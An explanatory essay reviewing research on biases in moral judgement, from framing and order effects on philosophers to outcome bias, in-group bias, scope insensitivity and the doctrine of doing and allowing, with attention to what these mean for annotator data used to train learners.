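Philosophers often use their own verdicts on imagined cases as evidence for or against a moral theory. Some argue that the results of experiments on laypeople need not apply to experts, a reply that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this with trolley cases, choices between acting and not acting, and cases where the same conduct turns out well or badly by luck. The order of the cases shifted philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups.

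In the 2012 experiment, order also appeared to change the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards, but this finding didn't replicate in 2015. The doctrine of double effect, which separates Push from Switch, says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who read the Switch-type cases first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the Push-type cases first. In 2015, the shares were 59% and 62%, respectively.

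The 2015 experiment was designed to give expertise the best chance of reducing these effects. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This group spent about twice as long on each trolley case as the other participants. Neither the extra reflection nor philosophical training reduced the effects of wording or order, although the samples were large enough to detect even a small reduction. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected than other philosophers. When Switch came second, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% to 56% among specialists in ethics and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since this comparison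 included only 99 of them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised, and they still suspect the effects fade at some level of expertise. Their subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from specialised knowledge. They also tested only famous puzzles, which should have favoured philosophers who already knew them.

Asking people for principles instead of verdicts may not avoid the problem. Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect more often after reading Push (60%) than after reading Drop (50%), although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. They seem to have disliked the physical shove and then endorsed a principle that condemned it.

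### Disgust, an effect that shrank

There is weaker evidence that disgust at something unrelated, such as a bad smell, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly, although many researchers believed it did. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of only d = 0.11, with the strongest results for smells and tastes. After they corrected for publication bias, the estimate was −0.01. Design flaws were common in these experiments, so Landy and Goodwin treat their estimate as an upper limit.

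The correction removed even more from the valence framing effect (0.28, compared with 0.12), but the remaining effect was still clearly above zero. On this evidence, the wording of a moral question deserves far more attention than the smell of the room where someone answers it.

### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses these experiments against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

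1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing affects people's intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. In those circumstances, moral intuitions therefore need support from other beliefs.

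The reason for the second premise is that contradictory verdicts on equivalent descriptions can't both be right. The conclusion is modest, because people's moral judgements may still be true and even justified, as long as they can give reasons for them.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but objects to the second. Every source of belief, including eyesight, makes some errors, so the important question is how likely a frame is to change the verdict. She estimates this from the gaps between groups. In one experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants first read about him lying to a stranger and later to a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. From this 22-point gap, she infers that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. Across 30 statistically significant effects,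 the estimated share of people whose verdict would stay the same averages 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable risk of error is 45%, and Demaree-Cotton argues that the risk for moral intuitions is well below that.

McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between groups doesn't show how many individuals would switch. The gap gives only the minimum, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the largest share of judgements that could have stayed the same, and the true share may be lower. She also left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice rather than a moral judgement. By her method, at most 50% of people would have answered it consistently.

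Sinnott-Armstrong's side has a difficulty too, because people who reverse their verdict when the wording changes are wrong under one wording but right under the other. If 20% of people do this and both wordings are equally common, framing guarantees only that at least 10% of all answers are wrong. The guaranteed error rate would reach 45% only if 90% of people reversed their verdicts. The true rate could be much higher, because people who answer consistently may be consistently wrong, but framing experiments can't detect that.

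Outside the laboratory, several frames may act on one judgement at once. If five independent frames each had a 20% chance of deciding a verdict, the chance that at least one of them did would be 67%. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and replies that nobody has tested how frames combine. McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is acceptable also depends on the stakes. A mistaken moral judgement can end a friendship or, when a jury makes it, put someone in prison.

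Another reply is that strong moral convictions may resist framing. Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording or context could shake his belief that it is wrong to torture, humiliate and rape a child. Most framing experiments use unusual dilemmas on which people have weak opinions, and Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or vanish when attitudes are strong. The reply is plausible for convictions like Shafer-Landau's, but the experiments did not test them. It is less reassuring about contested questions, where people are more likely to consult moral data. Philosophers who reported stable opinions about trolley cases were still affected by order, so feeling settled on a question does not guarantee a stable judgement.

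Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that changing one's mind after reading another case can be reasonable. They distinguish genuine order effects, measured after participants have seen every case, from updating effects, measured while they are still going through the cases. Someone who judges Push and then Switch may have learned something from Push, such as that diverting the trolley also sacrifices a person. Horne and Livengood add that if any sensitivity to order discredited a judgement, memory, testimony and perception would be discredited too.

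This is a fair criticism of most trolley experiments, since participants rate each case as they read it. It is less convincing for experts who already know both cases and have little to learn from rereading one. The 2012 finding about the doctrine of double effect counts as a genuine order effect, because philosophers stated their principles after reading all the cases, but it failed to replicate. A better test would be to ask everyone to rate both cases again at the end. If Push had taught people something about Switch, both groups would know it by then, and their ratings should converge. The criticism does not apply to valence framing, where each group reads only one wording and has no earlier case to learn from.

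The debate so far concerns only verdicts that flip. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing would be a problem for moral philosophy even if verdicts were fairly stable, because it also changes how strongly people hold them. Someone who rates an action 5 instead of 6 on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scale still thinks it is bad, but a learner that fits numerical ratings will treat the one-point difference as a difference in value.

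## Do group membership, numbers and luck distort moral judgement?

Group membership and luck shift people's moral judgements, while numbers often matter surprisingly little. Outcome bias, in which people judge the same decision more harshly because it happened to end badly, is well established. In-group bias is also well established when people cooperate or give money, but the evidence is mixed when they judge wrongdoing. The identifiable victim effect, a greater willingness to help one named person than anonymous victims, was a classic finding but has failed in recent replications.

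Changing the wording or order changes the question. The effect of a victim's nationality also depends on the annotator's nationality, so recruiting different annotators can change the result.

Many of the experiments below measure donations or cooperation, not verdicts, but a learner can infer values from those choices too.

### In-group bias

In a typical cooperation experiment, a player decides how much money to give up for a partner, who belongs either to the player's own group or to another one. A meta-analysis of such experiments found that people cooperate more with their own group (d = 0.32). With an effect of that size, a random person paired with an insider cooperates more than a random person paired with an outsider about 59% of the time. The bias appears even in minimal groups, which researchers create from arbitrary characteristics. Its strength varies between people, and those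 who favour their own political side also tend to favour their own minimal group.

In a replication on charitable giving with 1,403 Americans, participants also preferred to help their own group (d = 0.52). In another experiment, 1,835 Americans said how much of an imagined $5 payment they would donate to save sick children. They offered less when the children's names and nationality were Russian than when they were American (d = 0.24).

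Evidence that people excuse wrongdoing by their own group is weaker. Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2007 that people were more forgiving of a selfish act by an in-group member. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* repeated the experiment with 610 Americans in minimal groups and ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. The original result did not replicate. The minimal groups showed some favouritism, while the political groups instead showed hostility to the other side. Six experiments in France and the United States tested the opposite prediction, that people judge rule-breakers from their own group more harshly, and found no substantial difference (d = −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06).

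Group membership may also affect which moral principles people endorse. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) adapted the footbridge dilemma so that sacrificing one man saves 100 people trapped in a bus. Some of the 88 students read that the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic, while the others read that he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the sacrifice and general principles, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number.

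Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, when the victim was Chip. The estimated gap was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale for students one standard deviation left of the sample's average, and almost zero for students equally far to the right. A second experiment, with 176 people, used an overcrowded lifeboat and changed only the name of the injured man thrown overboard. The gap among liberals was about 0.4 points, and conservatives again showed no reliable difference.

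When the story was about the Iraq War, conservatives were more willing, by about 0.7 points, to accept civilian deaths as a side effect of an attack if Americans killed Iraqis than if Iraqis killed Americans. This version changed the attackers as well as the victims, so part of the gap may reflect what participants thought of each side's cause.

Participants would not have defended these shifts. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87% said that a victim's race should not affect whether it is permissible to harm them for a greater good, and the same share said this of nationality. Uhlmann and colleagues also gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story. All of them wrote that race should not count, and 24 gave exactly the same answers to both versions. But the version they read first still affected their answers. Liberals who began with Tyrone tended to reject both sacrifices, while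 those who began with Chip were more favourable to both. A developer who checked these students for consistency would have found almost no bias, because the students carried their first reaction over to the second story.

These experiments are suggestive at best, because the samples were small, most of the key results only just reached statistical significance, and there seems to be no direct replication. If the effect is real, it is more complicated than simple favouritism, because the shifts depended on participants' politics.

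Whether people may favour those close to them is a separate moral question. In the same survey, 54% of respondents thought their social distance from the victim was relevant, and 62% thought age was.

### Favouring one's own species

Lucius Caviola and other psychologists have studied speciesism, which means giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. Using a questionnaire, they found that people differ considerably in how speciesist they are and that each person's score is stable over several weeks. People with high scores also tend to score higher on measures of racism and sexism. This correlation doesn't show that speciesism is a mistake, since two attitudes can be correlated when only one is unjustified.

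Experiments by Wilks, Caviola and others asked people whom to save when humans and animals were in danger. Almost all adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. The researchers infer that people probably learn the adult view from those around them. There is little doubt that adults put humans first, but they could also defend this by pointing to differences in mental abilities, so the choice alone can't show that species membership motivates them.

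### Insensitivity to numbers

In 1991, William Desvousges and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in Georgia about migrating birds dying in oil ponds. Each person said how much their household would pay for wire-net covers to prevent the deaths. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

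The amounts households said they would pay hardly rose with the number of birds. Limited budgets would keep a household from paying 100 times as much for 100 times as many birds, but they don't explain so small a rise. A learner that took the answers literally would value each bird at 4 cents in the smallest version and about 0.04 cents in the largest.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so respondents who focused on the percentages may have seen three small problems of similar size. The researchers excluded 29% of the answers, more than half of them because people named no amount. Exxon funded the research while facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it had an interest in discrediting such surveys.

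*Contingent Valuation Surveys* disputes the claim that few other studies had used separate groups to test whether people would pay more for a larger amount, and counts more than 30. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. One such test, *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), compared what people would pay for a comprehensive set of protections with what they would pay for part of it. Separate groups offered significantly more for the larger set, but people who valued both did not. This is surprising, because people who see both can compare them directly.

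Such a test is also easy to pass, since people need only pay reliably more for more. With a large enough sample, a rise from $80 to $88 would pass even though the number of birds had grown a hundredfold. So people don't ignore numbers altogether, but their answers can fall far short of any plausible value per bird or per life.

Compassion fade is the more extreme claim that people help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 95 samples with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual helping. Group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, which counts against the common explanation that people grow numb to large-scale suffering. Instead, people expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would make less difference.

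The experiment with the sick children also compared one child with eight. Treatment cost $500,000 in total in either case, but participants offered about $3 on average whether the money would save one child or eight. Donations did not rise with the number of children, which shows insensitivity to numbers, but they did not fall either, so there was no compassion fade. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since about 36% of those who read about named American children offered the full amount. But the limit did not hide the smaller donations to Russian children.

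More victims can attract more help when people see several appeals at once. In *Compassion for all*, Meier analysed projects on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals together, and found that projects with more apparent victims raised more money. Unlike the experimenters, Meier could not randomly assign the number of victims in each appeal, so appeals with more victims may have differed in other ways. The evidence that people give too little weight to numbers is stronger than the evidence that more victims generally reduce help.

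### The identifiable victim effect

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports experiments in which people who had earned $5 for filling in a survey could donate some of it to a charity. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.14. People who read Rokia's story together with the statistics gave only $1.43.

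Small and colleagues found that telling people they tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones lowered donations to the identified victim without raising donations to statistical victims. This made giving more equal, but only by reducing help overall.

Later evidence casts doubt on whether the effect exists. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects found an average correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.10. The largest study included had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. They estimated a correlation of 0.002 and concluded that the evidence strongly favoured no effect.

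The Replication Index blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull estimates towards zero twice, by assuming in advance how large a real effect is likely to be and by giving weight to a model in which the effect is exactly zero. This is a reason not to treat 0.002 as precise, but the largest study supports the same conclusion without any such correction.

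Maier and colleagues also repeated the 2007 experiments. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records this as a failed replication, in which identifying the victim explained between 0% and 0.3% of the variation in donations. Even the top of that range corresponds to a d of only about 0.11. The two studies are not strictly equivalent, because the donations in the replication were hypothetical, whereas participants in 2007 gave away real money. The experiment with the sick children was also a replication. Kogut and Ritov had originally found that naming and picturing a victim increased help mainly when there was only one victim, but the replication found no such pattern in donations, distress or sympathy.

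The identifiable victim effect now looks very small or absent as a general feature of human judgement, though it may be strong in some settings, such as a televised appeal that shows a child's face to millions of people. A learner that corrected for the gap reported in 2007 would probably add a bias to its data.

### Outcome bias and moral luck

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias in 1988. In one case, a physician recommends a bypass operation that would relieve a patient's pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Participants rated the physician's decision as better when the patient survived than when he died. They knew the odds, so the outcome gave them no information about whether the decision had been reasonable. A later preregistered replication also found the effect.

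Philosophers call a similar problem moral luck. Two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who stumbles into the road. Many people feel this driver is more to blame, yet they also think nobody is to blame for what they can't control.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people hold both views. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. The story has two versions: Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth returns to find hers standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each.

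| Judgement | Effect of outcome when people read one case (d) | Effect when they read both (d) | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Permissibility ratings did not differ reliably in either experiment. When participants saw both cases, a small minority accounted for the remaining effect on wrongness and blame, but more than a third would still have punished the two mothers differently.

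A second story, about a toymaker who uses imported paint without testing it for lead, gave similar results. Of 320 people who read both endings, 89% rated the decision equally wrong whether or not children died, but only 55% assigned equal punishment. When people read only one ending, the outcome had a very large effect on punishment (d = 1.07).

In these comparisons, participants may have repeated their first rating to look consistent, as the students who read about Tyrone and Chip may have done. The version with the bad outcome always came first, so the effect of order is unknown. But Kneer and Machery also asked people directly whether Anna's conduct was just as wrong as Beth's, and 87% agreed, while only 52% agreed that the two deserved the same punishment. In another group, who considered the principle without first reading a story, about three-quarters said that luck should make no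 difference to wrongness or blame. A wish to look consistent is therefore unlikely to explain everything.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, seems to explain why the outcome matters when people see only one case. In a further experiment with 566 participants, those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, and those who read about Beth put it at 47%. Those who read about Anna did not think she had known more about the danger, but they agreed more strongly that she should have expected an accident.

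The higher estimate could also be reasonable, because an accident is some evidence that the situation was dangerous. That defence doesn't apply to the bypass case, where participants knew the exact risk. It is only a partial defence in the bath case, because negligence depends on what the mother could have known when she left the room.

There is good evidence of outcome bias when people judge one case at a time, as annotators often do when rating conduct. When people see two cases that differ only in outcome, most say the outcome should not affect wrongness or blame. Many still think it should affect punishment, so that effect is harder to call a bias.

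### Which effects depend on the choice of annotators?

A developer can change the effect of in-group bias by recruiting different people. Suppose that annotators from countries A and B rate how important it is to save various victims, and each rates victims from their own country 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. If half of the annotators come from each country, victims from both countries receive the same average rating. If 90% come from A, victims from A receive an average rating 4 points higher (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5).

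A politically balanced sample does not always give a neutral result. In the trolley experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues, changing the name shifted liberals' ratings by about 0.8 points and conservatives' by almost nothing. An even mix of the two groups would still show a gap of about 0.4 points, because conservatives had no opposite bias to offset the liberals'.

| Effect | Likely influence on the data | Would different annotators change it? |
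|---|---|---|
| In-group bias in helping | Favours the groups to which most annotators belong | Yes, and opposing preferences can cancel |
| Reactions to a victim's race or nationality | Depends on annotators' politics, if the findings hold | Yes |
| Speciesism | Favours humans | In strength, but rarely in direction among adults |
| Insensitivity to numbers | Undervalues large groups relative to small ones | Probably little |
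| Identifiable victim effect | Little or none on average | Little to change |
| Outcome bias | Counts against people whose decisions turn out badly | Probably little |

The entries for numbers and outcomes are partly guesses, because most of these studies sampled Americans and few compared cultures. Still, no one has identified a population whose judgements could balance the rest by being consistently more lenient towards unlucky people than lucky ones. Speciesism is similarly hard to offset. It resembles in-group bias, but a developer can't recruit annotators from the other group because every annotator is human.

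## When is a pattern in moral judgement a bias and when is it a value?

Experiments can show that something shifts people's moral judgements, but not whether it should. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least five tests for telling a bias from a value. The tests give a fairly clear answer about shifts caused by wording, which nearly every moral view implies are errors. They do not settle whether it is a mistake to judge acts more harshly than omissions or to favour one's own group.

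| Test | Wording | Acts and omissions | Own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disown the influence | Probably | Often not | Yes for race and nationality, less so for personal closeness |
| It makes verdicts inconsistent | Yes | Not in itself | Not in itself |
| It lowers overall welfare | When the options differ in value | When inaction does more harm | When outsiders would benefit more |
| Its origin undermines it | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
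| It fails the reversal test | Not applicable | Hardly applicable | Sometimes |

### What people disown

The simplest test is whether people reject an influence once they learn of it. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, points out that people would easily recognise the different descriptions in a framing experiment as the same situation. Once they recognise this in the disease problem, they will struggle to explain why "saved" should favour one programme and "die" the other.

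In the survey by Uhlmann and colleagues, most students said a victim's race or nationality should not count, but just over half thought social distance was relevant. By this test, favouring a compatriot is a bias, but favouring a friend may not be.

Many people defend the distinction between acts and omissions when asked about it. Some participants in the vaccination experiments said they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine, but less so for deaths from the flu. Yet the bias largely disappeared when Baron presented an argument based on the Golden Rule. According to this argument, if you were a girl with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine would cut the risk to 5 in 10,000, you would want whoever decides for you to choose the vaccine, so you should choose it for others. Participants evidently found this persuasive, but they had not heard the best arguments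 for the other side.

People may also follow a principle they can't state. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that some moral judgements fit well-known legal or philosophical principles that the people making them aren't explicitly aware of. Someone who can't defend a distinction therefore hasn't necessarily rejected it. Cushman and Greene also conclude that people derive their principles from their judgements. Endorsing a principle is therefore weaker evidence of a value than it seems, because the person may only be describing their own habits.

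### Consistency

Verdicts are inconsistent if they differ when nothing that matters has changed. Framing effects fail this test.

A person who always judges harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions is applying one rule consistently. Someone whose rule is never to intervene is also consistent if they let the injured deer die in one of the paired frames and live in the other. They are inconsistent only if they claim that nothing matters to them except what happens to the deer.

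Favouring one's own group can be consistent too. An American and a Russian who each put their own country's children first will disagree about whom to save. Someone who thinks all children have an equal claim on everyone will conclude that at least one of them is wrong. A defender of special obligations can reply that the two have different duties because they belong to different countries. The students who read about Tyrone and Chip are easier to fault because their answers conflicted with their own moral premise. They wrote that race should not count, but their answers depended on which name they read first.

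### Baron's welfare test

Baron calls a pattern of decisions a bias if it departs from the choices that would best achieve people's goals. He starts by asking what reasons we have to encourage others to follow a norm. He argues that these reasons can't come from the norms we already hold, because those are in question, so they must come from our concern for our own goals and for other people's.

Baron argues that each of us has reason to prefer that others follow a norm against both harmful acts and harmful omissions, rather than one against harmful acts alone, because they will then help us whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, including the cost to them. We have no reason to encourage a distinction between acts and omissions for its own sake. Baron allows one exception. If most people would want doctors to withhold life-sustaining treatment but would not want to be killed, a norm that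 separates the two would serve their goals.

This test does not fully settle whether the effect of wording is a bias. Both programmes in the disease problem lead to 400 expected deaths, so someone who counts only expected deaths loses nothing by switching between them. If the safe programme saved 190 people instead of 200, a wording that led people to choose it would result in ten more expected deaths.

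Favouring one's own group lowers welfare whenever the same help would do more good elsewhere. But some partiality may raise welfare, since parents usually know what their own children need. Baron leaves open how people should balance their own goals against those of others, so his argument doesn't establish how much partiality is too much.

The main objection is that Baron assumes his conclusion from the start. Someone who believes that rights matter in themselves will not agree to set that belief aside and consider only goals. His own evidence suggests that many people think this way. In one study, 39% of participants would have voted for a 100% tax on gasoline, and 48% of those who would have voted against it thought it would do more good than harm. Asked why they opposed it anyway, 85% of this last group cited unfairness and 75% cited the harm to some people. Baron treats these votes as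 departures from the right standard, but a critic can treat them as evidence that people value other things besides total benefit.

### Can a judgement's origin discredit it?

A debunking argument discredits a judgement by explaining where it came from. It usually has three steps:

1. A particular process leads people to make the judgement.
2. That process responds to something with no moral importance.
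3. The judgement therefore doesn't support the moral distinction that people draw from it.

Kumar and Campbell, quoted in Butterfill's *Lecture 06*, argue that we should not draw a moral distinction between two similar cases if the cause of our different reactions to them does not justify those reactions. This argument works well against wording effects, since no serious moral theory gives weight to whether the same outcome is described as "200 saved" or "400 die".

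In a 2005 debunking argument about trolley cases, the philosopher Peter Singer suggested that people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because their ancestors faced violence at close quarters, whereas killing by flipping a switch is too recent for evolution to have shaped a reaction to it. How long a method of killing has existed doesn't matter morally, so in his view the aversion to pushing deserves no weight. *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) contrasts Singer with philosophers who are very reluctant to accept a moral theory that conflicts with intuition.

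Debunkers often cite the dual-process model proposed by the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. In this model, fast, unconscious processes typically produce judgements that fit rights and duties, while slow, conscious reasoning typically produces judgements that weigh costs and benefits. If the model is right, refusing to sacrifice one person for five might be a gut reaction that people have failed to correct.

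If the model is right, people should be less willing to approve of the sacrifice when they have to answer quickly or while memorising a pattern of dots, and more willing when they have more time or are told to think carefully. A meta-analysis pooled 68 such studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (g = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). With an effect of that size, a random person in the more reflective condition would approve of the sacrifice more strongly than a random person in the other condition about 52% of the time. Correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate to −0.02. The estimate was 0.03 in studies that used only dilemmas with direct bodily harm, which Greene considers the best test.

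Support for the model was slightly stronger in studies that confirmed that the manipulation had worked (0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.21), but these results did not differ reliably from the others. Twelve studies also included cases in which the harmful act does more harm than good, so that researchers could separate concern for outcomes from mere willingness to harm. The estimate from these studies was also 0.11, but its interval included zero.

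The manipulations may have been too weak to change how people think. If so, we can learn little from the studies, but they still don't support Greene's model. Some critics argue that sacrificial dilemmas measure cost-benefit thinking badly. They may well be right, but most of the other evidence for the model comes from the same dilemmas. The meta-analysis removes much of the experimental support for the claim that reflection leads people to weigh costs and benefits, although it doesn't refute the model.

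Even strong evidence for the model would establish only the first step of the debunking argument. A fast judgement can be right, and deciding whether a process responds to something important requires a view about what is important.

The same difficulty arises for acts and omissions. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that the distinction first affects people's non-moral judgements about cause and intention, which then shape their moral judgements. This origin counts against the moral judgements if people exaggerate how much an act causes, but supports them if acts really do cause harm in a way that omissions don't. Philosophers disagree about which is true. On a common account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, so someone who forgets to water a plant causes its death.

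The origins of favouring one's own group also look suspicious. Baron notes that chauvinism could spread because chauvinist nations defeat others and pass on their norms, which is no reason to adopt it. But evolution presumably also shaped parents' love for their children, and few people would give that up after hearing the explanation.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, devised a way to detect it in judgements about consequences. They imagine a medically safe treatment that would raise people's intelligence. Some people expect the overall results to be bad, perhaps because cleverer people would compete more or invent worse weapons. The test then runs as follows:

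1. Take the quantity that someone thinks should not increase, here intelligence.
2. Ask whether a decrease would be good.
3. If they think a decrease would also be bad, they must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Only a few of the possible levels can be optimal in this way, so ask why the present level should be one of them.
5. If they have no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

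Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably kept the ratio of heart size to body size near its best value. Changing everyone's height by four inches would make clothes, buildings and vehicles fit badly, for no obvious benefit. A change may also carry a small chance of a very large loss.

Since the costs and risks of a change are hard to weigh, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment would exactly offset the damage. Most people would presumably accept the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they originally were. If they should not damage their brains to prevent this, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even without the poison. Anyone who judges that they should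 not has already taken the costs and risks into account.

The reversal test doesn't apply to wording, because wording isn't a quantity that can be raised or lowered. It also does little to settle the dispute over acts and omissions. In the double reversal test, people keep their higher intelligence by doing nothing and can return to the old level only by poisoning themselves. Someone who strongly prefers inaction would refuse the poison whether or not they thought higher intelligence was better. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the distinction between acting and allowing might matter, but set it aside because they consider only consequences.

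The reversal test can challenge a particular degree of partiality. Suppose a country spends 1% of its budget on foreign aid, and a voter thinks that both 2% and 0.5% would have worse consequences. The voter should be able to explain why 1% is best. A voter who wants to abolish foreign aid passes the test without giving any reason, even though this position is more partial. The test detects attachment to the present level but can't show whether partiality is justified. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they missed one way to answer it.

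### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, illustrates this with two cases in which Bob has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he reaches a hospital. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then arrive too late. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can clear the way only by pushing it downhill onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second, although Victor would die if Bob did either.

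According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to it or failing to stop it. Foot held that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help, so doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it.

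Warren Quinn defended this ranking of the rights by arguing that if others may injure or kill a person whenever they would gain more than that person would lose, the person has no real say over their own body. Their body would belong to the community, to use as its interests required. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that other rules would also give people some say. For example, a rule that gave special protection to the upper half of the body would do so, though nobody would find it convincing.

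Woollard argues that doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, while a duty to prevent harm intrudes on what belongs to the helper. People therefore need protection from harm and some freedom not to help. Ownership also affects how she classifies cases. Suppose a car is shielding Victor from a boulder and Bob drives it away. On her view, Bob allows the harm if the car is his own and does the harm if it is Victor's.

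Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight. In his analysis, a person does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would not. The number of alternatives seems morally irrelevant. Bennett suggested that killing usually looks worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. Howard-Snyder replied with the case of an assassin whose accomplice will shoot the victim if the assassin hesitates. Most of what the assassin could do would still end in the victim's death, so Bennett's analysis implies that an assassin who fires the shot merely allows the death.

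Shelly Kagan criticised attempts to define the distinction between doing and allowing harm. One proposal is that people merely allow a harm if it would have happened had they never existed. Kagan imagined a king who lets his penniless younger brother starve. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the proposal wrongly implies that the king killed him. Kagan also considered asking what would have happened if the person had reacted differently, but under that test every failure to save someone counts as doing harm, so the distinction disappears.

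Baron objects more generally that philosophers often defend the doctrine with intuitions about cases like these, and he thinks people learned those intuitions by mistake. Quinn and Woollard partly avoid this objection because they argue from what it means for a body to belong to someone. But their argument still needs the premise that people's bodies do belong to them in this strong sense, which a consequentialist can reject.

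Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the disease problem that people dislike a loss more than a missed gain, and that wording can change whether they see an outcome as one or the other. If the doctrine of doing and allowing rests on the same reaction, intuitions about it may be just as unreliable. Frances Kamm responded to this argument in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998). In later work she described a driver taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach their town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six people stand to lose lives they now have, yet running the one over still seems wrong, so the difference between losses and missed gains can't explain the whole intuition.

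Kamm also argued that wording doesn't change who is doing harm, because in nearly all cases that depends on what would have happened without the agent. Colombo replied that this presupposes a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A further complication is that, in experiments by Cushman and others, people's moral opinion of a behaviour affected whether they classified it as doing or allowing.

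Even if the doctrine is correct, it doesn't justify every result that psychologists call omission bias. Quinn meant it as a claim about how much justification a harm needs. Two unjustified harms can be equally bad, and John has no good reason to make his tennis opponent ill in either ending of the story. Quinn's version therefore doesn't support the participants who thought recommending the dressing was worse.

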